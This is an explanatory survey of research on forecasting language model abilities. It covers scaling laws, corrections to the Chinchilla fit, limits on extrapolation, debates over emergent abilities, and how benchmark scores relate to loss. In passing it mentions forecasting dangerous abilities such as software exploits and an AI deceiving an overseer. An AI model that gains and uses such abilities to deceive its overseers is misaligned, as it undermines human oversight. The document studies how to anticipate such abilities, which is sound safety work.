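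Averaging also removes most of the random variation. If the penalty has a standard deviation of 2.5 nats across tokens, its average over 10 million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.0008 nats. The true figure is higher because tokens in real text are not independent. By comparison, a test of 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points when the model gets half of them right. OpenAI said it chose loss because it has low noise.

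Finally, the loss is close to what training minimises. A model that has learned to predict text needs no other skill to do well on held-out text, whereas an exam may also require it to follow a format. Microsoft AI found that details such as how a file marks the end of a line could affect scores on coding problems. When loss is measured, the model also receives the actual text before each token it predicts, which limits how much one mistake can affect later predictions.

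Theorists have tried to explain why the curve should follow a power law (a formula in which multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the reducible loss). They have found power laws in simplified models of learning where a few features of the data matter a lot and a long tail of others matters less and less, so a larger model gains by learning more of the tail. For real language models, the evidence for a power law is still mostly that the curves fit.

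### Dividing compute between size and data

A developer can spend the same compute on a large model with little data or a small one with a lot. A curve in compute alone therefore works only if the small runs and the large run divide it by a consistent rule. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that keeps model size and data apart:

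L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a sample of D tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula, along with two other methods, to find the best way to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. On that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times as large on less than twice the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each.

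They tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model called Gopher had used the same compute for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. A later estimate of the formula, by Besiroglu and colleagues, gives a similar picture for the loss:

| Model | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited data | Total reducible loss |
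|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate. Developers usually lower it during a run, and a model reaches its best loss when the decline ends as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, regardless of the amount of data. Loss measured partway through such a run is higher than the final loss of a shorter run with its own schedule, so training on less data looked worse than it was. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues used. Porian and colleagues later found other causes, including whether researchers count the parameters that encode the vocabulary.

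A scaling law therefore predicts the results of a particular training recipe. Kaplan and colleagues saw smooth trends over many orders of magnitude, and a developer who followed their rule might have predicted its own loss correctly but missed how much lower the loss could be with the same compute. Someone forecasting a competitor's model, or the best model two years from now, also has to allow for better recipes.

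The Chinchilla formula contained errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 245 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph, left out five outliers, and fitted the formula again. The estimated irreducible loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82, and the exponent for data rose from 0.285 to 0.366. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the original formula gives a loss of 1.92 and the new one gives 1.97.

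The original team confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early. The team also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in its paper. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the rounding alone raises the data term of the predicted loss by about 0.04 nats, or 13%, at 100 billion tokens. The early stopping also made the published uncertainty range for one exponent too narrow. A range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

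The new estimates also show why a forecaster cannot take the exponent b from one study and the irreducible loss c from another. If a developer divides compute optimally, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of αβ/(α + β), which is about 0.18 here. The worked example used 0.05, which Kaplan and colleagues found using a formula with no irreducible loss. If a formula has a larger irreducible loss, the rest of the loss has to fall faster to match the same data.

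### How far can forecasters extrapolate?

A curve that fits existing runs well may still predict new ones badly. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to all the runs in one part of the original data, and it described them well. They then fitted it only to runs with low compute and tested it on runs with much more compute. The predictions got worse, and the error grew as the gap in compute widened.

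In their own experiments, with models of up to 2 billion parameters, the formula stayed accurate up to about 20 times the compute of the largest run used to fit it. From 100 times, its accuracy fell quickly. At about 1,000 times, its average error on new runs was 11 times its error on the runs used for fitting.

Li and Maddison propose a different formula that imitates training step by step and accounts for the batch size (how much text the model processes before each adjustment). It fitted the small runs less closely than the Chinchilla formula did, but its error in predicting new runs over the same 1,000-fold gap was less than a third as large.

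Marin extrapolated 300-fold and OpenAI 10,000-fold, well beyond the 20-fold limit that Li and Maddison found, but the tasks differed. A developer forecasting its own run needs to predict only one point on one curve, usually for a configuration chosen by the same rule as its small runs. Li and Maddison tested the formula on many combinations of model size and data, including poor ones. They also used much smaller models, so their limit is a warning about the method rather than a general maximum.

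*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* tested a harder case, in which developers run short of text and train on the same text repeatedly. The researchers fitted a formula to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, then used it to predict the loss of models with 60 to 600 million, some of them trained on the same text 64 times. The typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the models used for fitting, and the researchers concluded that the formula extrapolates cleanly. Predictions this accurate may be good enough for deciding whether to collect more data, but in the worked example an 8% error would be 0.19 nats, about two-thirds of the reduction in loss from a thousandfold increase in compute.

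*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends leaving some of the small runs out of the fit to test the curve, and repeating runs with different random seeds. These checks reveal some errors before the developer commits a larger budget. But uncertainty about the exponent matters more with each further tenfold increase in scale, and a change in the training method or the data can change the curve.

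### Tuning the small models

Small runs can mislead a forecaster if the developer has not tuned them well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters under many combinations of settings. They fitted a scaling law to the best results at each size and tested it on a model with 268 million parameters. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 16, they could not estimate it reliably, and with 64, it was clear but extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256 combinations.

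Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying 4 random combinations therefore gives about a 28% chance of finding at least one in that range for the smaller model, and about 73% for the larger.

Poor tuning also makes the forecast loss too low, because it raises the loss of the smallest models most and makes the curve look too steep. In the worked example, if poor tuning raised the loss of the smallest run from 2.96 to 3.00, a forecaster who knew the irreducible loss would estimate b at about 0.057 and forecast a loss of 2.37 for a thousand times the compute.

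Tuning small models thoroughly takes relatively little compute. When model size and data grow together, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But thorough tuning does not ensure accurate predictions far beyond the sizes used for fitting. Lourie and colleagues tested their predictions on a model about 8 times as large as the largest one used for fitting, which means about 60 times the compute. When they extended the curves further, small errors compounded. They fitted several scaling laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs per size, and the laws agreed near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss.

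How researchers fit the loss curve can even reverse their decision about which design is better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a workable range. The first design did better at the sizes they tested. The second appeared to overtake it at larger sizes when they let each design have its own irreducible loss, but not when they assumed the same irreducible loss for both. They preferred the first design, partly because it did better at the sizes they had data for.

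### Predicting loss on different data

A scaling law fitted to English web pages does not give the loss of a model trained on program code, and a new mix of training text may need a new ladder. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found a way to reuse the old one. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, some entirely code and others with none. They then paired models that had the same size and number of training tokens but different data. The losses of each pair followed a simple relationship:

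L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the loss of the model trained on the old dataset, measured on the same kind of text, and L₁ is the corresponding loss for the new dataset. E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses. K and κ come from fitting the pairs.

Suppose E₀ is 1.7 for web text, E₁ is 0.9 for code, K is 0.8 and κ is 1.1. A recipe that reaches a loss of 2.70 on web text should then reach 1.70 when the developer trains on code instead. If more compute lowers the web loss to 2.41, the code loss should fall to about 1.45.

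Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the relationship on six larger models, trained with 20 times the compute of any model used to fit it, and it extrapolated well. With as few as eight models trained on the new dataset, this method could give substantially better predictions than fitting a new law from scratch. However, all the models used the same design and training method, and the largest had 3.3 billion parameters.

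They also measured a single model's loss on kinds of text it had not trained on. The roughly constant gap that Kaplan and colleagues saw for books and Wikipedia does not hold for text that differs more from the training text. For a model trained on web text with little code, further improvements on web text brought smaller and smaller improvements on code. Even with unlimited compute, its predicted loss on code stayed well above that of a model trained on code.

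A developer that adds code or biology papers to its training mix can change the model's loss on those subjects without using more compute. A forecaster who knows only the compute budget would miss this change, even with an accurate loss curve for the old mix.

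## How can an ability appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly?

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, so it can fall smoothly while a model suddenly gets better at one thing. If a skill affects only one token in 10,000, as in the earlier example of software vulnerabilities, a larger model that lowers its loss on those tokens by 2 nats reduces the average by only 0.0002 nats. That is about a hundredth of the random variation that Kaplan and colleagues saw between runs.

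Many sudden changes can also add up to a smooth curve. If there were 10,000 such skills and models learned each in a single jump, but at different scales, the total loss would fall by 2 nats in 10,000 tiny steps. On a graph, this would look the same as steady improvement at everything. We can therefore infer little from a smooth loss curve about how any one skill develops.

Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. They write that any specific task is a "tiny slice" of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly.

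Some of the tokens in the average loss may predict performance much better than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues, who classed 9% of the tokens in ordinary text as key tokens. Models' perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on these tokens correlated at about −0.96 with their performance on downstream tasks. On the other 91%, the correlation was close to zero. A forecaster might therefore predict a dangerous ability better from the loss on a few relevant tokens than from the average, but would have to know which tokens are relevant.

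### The early examples

Ganguli and colleagues collected three cases from models that are now several years old. The best known is three-digit addition by GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. A group of Google models improved very little on a set of programming problems over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of them at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

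*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In the paper's graphs, performance stays near chance until models reach some scale, then rises well above chance. The paper concludes that extrapolating the results of smaller models would not have been enough to predict these abilities.

Results on the Word in Context test show how a flat performance curve can mislead. In this test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later did better than chance without either change, using about eight times as much compute.

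The scale at which an ability appears also depends on the training recipe. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, performed near chance. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, trained with less compute, did better than chance on all of them, perhaps because of better data. A forecaster who estimated the necessary scale from the older models would have overestimated it.

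### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of a correct answer = p^L

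For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model goes from five mistakes per ten tokens to two, but its score rises only to 11%. Removing most of the remaining two mistakes raises the score to 90%.

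The same formula can be written in terms of loss. If ℓ is the loss per token on the answer, then p = e^(−ℓ) and the score is e^(−Lℓ). The score stays close to zero until ℓ nears 1/L, where the score is 37%. It reaches that level at 0.1 nats per token for a 10-token answer and at 0.01 for a 100-token answer. The ability to do longer tasks therefore seems to appear later, even if the model improves steadily at every token.

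Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of getting none right on a 100-question test. The graph then shows zero, and the ability seems to be absent until a larger model shows it. Large gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. If there is no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, nobody can see how the score rises across that range.

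Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. Suppose the answers are ten tokens long, and a model gets every token right on half the questions but has an accuracy of 0.8 per token on the other half. Its average accuracy per token is 0.9, and it answers 55% of the questions correctly. A forecaster who knew only the average and assumed independent errors would predict 35%.

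### How well does the scoring explanation hold up?

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four versions of GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits rose suddenly with model size. They also scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score.

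They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks on which other researchers had reported many emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases used one of two scoring rules. One required the output to match the right answer exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option most likely. The tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families also make nearly 90,000 combinations, and some would show a jump by chance.

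Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that every jump has this cause.

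Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that nothing in their paper should be taken to mean that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Public accounts of the paper often went further than the evidence. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage of emergence "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the US House Science Committee wrote that the earlier work on emergence had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

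Wei and colleagues also considered this explanation in 2022. They measured the loss on the right answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were near chance. But this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also doubted that missing partial credit was the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to give credit for.

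The addition example suggests that scoring may explain only part of a jump. If each answer had three digits and the errors were independent, GPT-3's scores of 8% and 80% would mean that it got about 43% and 93% of the digits right. That rise is smaller, but still large for two neighbouring models in the series. This calculation is rough because GPT-3 does not always split numbers into single digits.

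### When does a smoother measure help a forecaster?

Explaining a jump is easier than predicting one. CSET points out that researchers developed the smoother measures only after they had seen the jumps. To forecast a jump, researchers have to choose the measure before training, show that it changes in small models, and know which value corresponds to success at the real task.

Even for simple tasks, it is not obvious which smooth measure to use. If the right answer to a sum is 8,315, an answer of 1,315 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble words. Token edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off. It did not separate easy questions from hard ones well, and it was only weakly related to the share of words that the models got completely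 right. The researchers considered another smooth measure but concluded that converting it back to that share would be too noisy to be useful.

Converting a smooth measure into a score also magnifies forecasting errors. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and a forecaster expects an accuracy of 98% per token, which gives a score of 13%. If the accuracy turns out to be 99%, the score is 37%. An error of one percentage point in the smooth measure has made the forecast of the ability wrong by nearly a factor of three.

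For some dangerous tasks, the all-or-nothing score matters most. An attacker gains little from a software exploit that is 90% correct, because it doesn't work. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network had 32 steps. If the steps were independent and the agent had one try at each, a 90% success rate per step would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. Completing it in 3 of 10 attempts would require about 96.3% per step, and 6 of 10 would require about 98.4%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so their completion rate rises less steeply with per-step reliability, but a small improvement in reliability can still make success common where it was rare.

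In this case a forecaster could at least count the steps. CSET describes a harder case, a RAND Corporation experiment on whether a language model helps people plan biological attacks. Groups of researchers, some with a model and some without, spent hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans. The models of the time did not seem to help. CSET doubts that anyone could easily find a smooth measure that would predict the scale at which models would start to help in such an experiment. Smaller models might be no use to the planners, in which case there would be no trend to extend.

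### Loss thresholds

Another approach keeps the idea of a sudden change but measures it against loss instead of model size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of tasks about every 43 billion tokens during training. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

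On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. The team also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on these four sets.

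Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. On their graphs, scores start to improve suddenly at the threshold and then rise gradually.

Du and colleagues also checked whether the scoring rule was responsible. On both sets of exam questions, the probability that the models gave to the right answer stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear, improved earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. But Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement does not reflect any knowledge of the subject. On questions with four options, a model can lower its average Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 by giving each option 25% instead of always being certain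 of option A, without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Du and colleagues apply the same objection to the BIG-Bench results. They calculate that only the largest model did better than guessing on the four tasks where the Brier score had seemed to improve smoothly. This calculation depends on their assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

A developer who knew the loss threshold for an ability could combine it with a loss forecast to estimate when the ability will appear. But a small error in the threshold can cause a large error in the compute estimate. The earlier worked example used a loss curve with an irreducible loss of 1.7, an exponent of 0.05 and a current loss of 2.70. On that curve, a developer would need about a million times the current compute to reach a loss of 2.20, but only about 160,000 times to reach 2.25.

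Researchers also can't find a threshold until some model has crossed it. The value of 2.2 describes abilities that Du and colleagues' models gained, so the threshold for an ability that no model has yet remains unknown. The value also applies only to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens. They add that new thresholds are not guaranteed to appear at larger scales.

### Identical recipes with different results

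Most scaling graphs show only one training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated runs many times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training data. On some tasks, models trained with the same recipe fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. But the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both mostly rose gradually. A graph based on one run per size could show either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on the seeds.

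Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any single token in each answer, which changes continuously. The runs still fell into two groups, so the split was not just an effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

They found a similar pattern in language models. Repeating full training runs would have cost too much, so they took a finished model with half a billion parameters, replaced parts of its last layers with random values, and trained it further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mix:

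- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to 0%, because the models did not answer in the required format.
- With 10%, some runs still scored close to 0%, and others scored 25% or more.
- With more than 20%, all the runs scored around 25% or higher.

A model three times as large scored around chance or better in every run when MMLU questions made up 10% of the training mix. With the same mix, the smaller model's loss on the MMLU answers also split into separate groups across runs, while its loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster. One therefore couldn't tell from the training loss which runs had learned to answer the questions.

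This could mislead a developer with a model ladder. Suppose the chance of learning an ability is 10%, 30% and 60% for three small models and 90% for the large model the developer plans to train. About a quarter of the time, none of the three small models will learn it, because 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 ≈ 0.25. The developer would then see no sign of an ability that the large model will probably have. Repeating the small runs would reveal the rising trend, and the developer could use it to forecast the large model's chance of learning the ability.

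The language models in these experiments were small, and restarting part of a finished model is not the same as training a new one. Zhao and colleagues also found that success became more common as models grew, so the largest models may vary less than these on abilities they have ample capacity to learn. The results matter most for abilities that models are only just becoming able to learn, which are often the ones forecasters want to predict.

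### Learning that the loss does not show

If averaging hides sudden changes, they should become visible when a model learns only one task. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models separately on ten tasks, such as adding binary numbers and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of the tasks, the best loss for each compute budget stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range of budgets, then dropped quickly. For those tasks, measuring loss instead of correct answers did not remove the jump.

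The models had been learning during the flat period. To add two numbers, a model has to keep track of the carry, the digit that moves over to the next column. Naidu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the carry from the activity inside the network, and the classifiers began to work before the loss dropped. The researchers then erased this information from a finished model that could add 16-bit numbers. Its loss rose from almost zero to 0.03, whereas erasing a random part of the activity made almost no difference. Most of the other early features they erased also mattered, although erasing one had no effect on the shorter sums.

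Naidu and colleagues suggest that these tasks give little reward for partial progress. A model that has learned some of the necessary steps still makes mistakes, and its loss falls only when the steps work together.

Measurements inside a model might therefore give a warning that neither the loss nor the test scores provide. But Naidu and colleagues knew what to look for because they knew the standard methods for solving their tasks. Nobody has a list of the steps involved in finding a new software flaw or deceiving an overseer. Many of the early features also faded in models with more compute, which would make them harder to use as a signal.

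Some jumps happen for the simpler reason that a small model has no way to do the task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. In the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, models with one layer also failed on the longer numbers at every width the researchers tried.

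Some evidence suggests that models that learn ordinary language can also change suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation of the model. All of this evidence comes from small models or artificial tasks. It shows that neural networks can change abruptly, but not how often large models gain useful or dangerous abilities this way.

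### Abrupt, unpredictable or surprising?

The debate about emergence has often mixed up three claims. An ability is abrupt if it goes from weak to strong over a small increase in scale. It is unpredictable if nobody could have forecast it from information available before training. It is surprising if people did not expect it, whether or not they could have.

An ability that appears abruptly can still be predictable. A forecaster who knows how accurate a model will be on each token and how long the answers are can use the formula for exact answers to calculate the model size at which the score will rise sharply. Scores on the retrieval task change even more abruptly, but anyone who knows how many layers the task requires can predict which models will fail. Wei and colleagues inferred that an ability was unpredictable because small models lacked it. This is right for someone who only extrapolates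 from small models' scores, but a forecaster may have other information.

A gradual change can also be hard to predict. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the chance of success mostly rose slowly with size, but near the middle of the rise nobody could predict whether a given run would succeed. Averages over many runs are of limited use to a developer that can afford only one large run.

Whether progress is surprising depends on the forecasters as well as the models. CSET describes forecasting competitions run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley. In 2021 the participants greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests in 2022. Their next forecasts, for 2023, were much more accurate. The early errors do not show that the progress was abrupt, or that a better method could not have predicted it.

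To test whether an ability is really abrupt, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that the jump remains with other scoring rules, prompts and subsets of the questions, and looking for a mechanism inside the model. To test whether the jump is unpredictable, someone has to write down a forecast without seeing the large model's results, then compare the two. Schaeffer and colleagues mainly re-analysed jumps that others had already reported, so their work is stronger evidence about abruptness than about what a developer could have known in advance.

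The distinction also affects how a developer should prepare. If an ability grows gradually, testing each new model gives some warning even if forecasts fail. If it is abrupt but predictable, the developer can start building safeguards while the tests still show nothing. If it is both abrupt and unpredictable, neither forecasts nor tests of earlier models give any warning, and the developer has to rely on precautions it takes for every large run.

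## How closely do benchmark scores follow loss?

Even when an ability grows gradually, a developer with an accurate loss forecast still has to convert that forecast into a test score. Many benchmarks, including MMLU, are multiple-choice tests, and calculating a score on them takes several steps. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that the relationship between scores and compute weakens over these steps.

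### From probabilities to a score

The testing software gives the model a question and looks up how much probability the model assigns to each listed answer as a continuation of the text. The first quantity is the loss on the right answer:

ℓ = −ln p(right answer)

This figure belongs to a single question. The probability of the right answer follows directly from it:

p(right answer) = e^(−ℓ)

Nothing is lost in this step, because each loss corresponds to exactly one probability. But the model spreads its probability over everything it could write, and much of it may go to text that is not on the list. The software therefore ignores all other text and calculates the right answer's share of the listed options:

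share = p(right answer) / Σ p(each listed answer)

Finally, the model gets 1 point if the right answer has the largest share and 0 points otherwise. Accuracy is the average number of points per question.

Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong answers 0.01. A larger model gives the right answer 0.04, but gives one wrong answer 0.05 and leaves the other two at 0.01.

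| Step | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 nats | 3.22 nats |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Share of the listed options | 40% | 36% |
| Points | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is twice as likely as the smaller model to write the right answer, so its loss on that answer is 0.69 nats lower. It still gets the question wrong because one wrong answer has become five times as likely.

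Models could plausibly go through such a stage. For example, when asked which gas plants take in to make sugar, a weak model may not predict the name of a gas. A better model does, so it gives more probability to carbon dioxide but also to oxygen, which many texts mention together with plants. It may learn to distinguish the two only later.

### Twelve benchmarks and five model families

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of public models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Some series contained models of different sizes and others contained checkpoints from a single training run, so compute increased along each series. For every question, the researchers measured how strongly the models' results correlated with compute at each step of the calculation. A rank correlation of 1 means that every increase in compute improved the result, and 0 means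 that there was no overall trend.

On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 when measured by the loss on the right answer. Only about 40% did when measured by the right answer's share of the probability given to the options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. The measures ranked in the same order, from most to least correlated with compute, in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

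The last drop is partly arithmetic, because a result that can only be 0 or 1 cannot improve steadily. Suppose only the largest of eight models gets a question right. This pattern is regular, but its rank correlation with compute is just 0.58. If the four largest models get it right, the correlation is 0.87. This does not explain the drop from 90% to 40%, because a share can take any value between 0 and 1.

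### Why a smoother score does not solve the problem

A measure can change smoothly and still be hard to predict from the loss. The Brier score has no cutoff between right and wrong, and using it made some apparent jumps in ability disappear. But on a multiple-choice test, it is calculated from the shares, which already depend on the wrong options. In the example above, the Brier score worsens from 0.48 to 0.63 while the loss on the right answer improves. On ARC Challenge, switching from shares to Brier scores made little or no difference to the correlations.

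Even the right answer's share does not determine whether the model gets the point. If that share is 40%, the model gets the point when the other three answers have 20% each, but not when one of them has the remaining 60%. The model is certain to get the point only when the share is above 50%.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these differences do not cancel out over thousands of questions. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.04 on every question and the three wrong answers a total of 0.09. If the model splits the 0.09 evenly, each wrong answer has 0.03 and the model gets every question right. If the split is 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, the model gets every question wrong. The average probabilities of right and wrong answers are the same in both cases, so to predict accuracy, a forecaster would have to know how the probability of the most likely wrong answer changes on each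 question.

It may be possible to predict the probabilities of individual options, because those of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But among cases in which the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed whole model families after the fact, and did not test whether trends for individual options in smaller models could forecast the results of larger ones. Their explanation covers only multiple-choice tests, although they suspect that something similar happens when models write their own answers.

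### Averages and single tasks

Forecasts of the average over many tasks have been more successful. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They found that the average error rate on 17 tasks followed a simple curve:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

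L is the loss on held-out web text, and ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss. The researchers estimated ε, k and γ from their models. If ε is 0.80, k is 4 and γ is 1, a model with a loss of 3.00 gets 60% of the answers wrong. The error rate falls to 54% at a loss of 2.75 and to 47% at 2.50, so each equal reduction in loss lowers the error rate by slightly more than the last.

The researchers fitted the curve to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the results of models with 6.9 billion. The next table shows each prediction's error as a percentage of the actual error rate. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. ARC Easy has simpler science questions than ARC Challenge. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage.

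| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | HellaSwag | ARC Easy | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 80% | 29% | 15% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 26% | 5% | 14% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 82% | 26% | 17% |

If a model gets 30% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a relative error of 80% means the forecast was either 54% or 6%. A forecast of the average can be accurate even when the forecasts for its parts are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the forecasts for four tasks are off by +12, +3, −6 and −9 percentage points, the forecast of their average is exactly right. Luck probably also contributed to the 0.05% error, since the same method was off by 3.6% for a smaller model that Gadre and colleagues trained on 900 billion tokens.

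These three forecasts could succeed even if the effects of wrong options do not cancel out. A fitted curve can account for these effects as long as their overall size changes smoothly with the loss. That is more likely when the models are trained on the same text, as they were within each forecast.

For safety, the average is often the wrong quantity to predict. A developer worried about software exploits needs a forecast of that one ability, which a good forecast for 17 other tasks does not provide. Gadre and colleagues also averaged only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 percentage points above chance. This rule sensibly avoids measuring noise, and they report that including tasks near chance does not invalidate their results. But the rule favours tasks on which small models already show progress, and the most worrying abilities may be ones that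 small models lack.

### How many tasks follow a regular curve?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. They looked for tasks on which the score improved smoothly and came close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential in the formula above. They found 18, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

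- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction, for example by falling at first and then rising.
- Noisy: the score tends to improve, but models with similar losses get very different results.
- Trendless: the score has no visible relationship with the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays low, rises steeply and then levels off.

Forecasters can still use a noisy trend, but their forecasts will have a wide range. They may also be able to use an inverse trend if it continues, but a forecaster who assumes that better models score higher will get the direction wrong. Breakthrough tasks have a regular S-shaped curve, but someone who has seen only the flat part cannot tell where the steep part begins.

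The 39% figure depends on how noisy a trend can be and still count as regular. It also comes from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, some of which may have been too weak to show a trend on the harder tasks.

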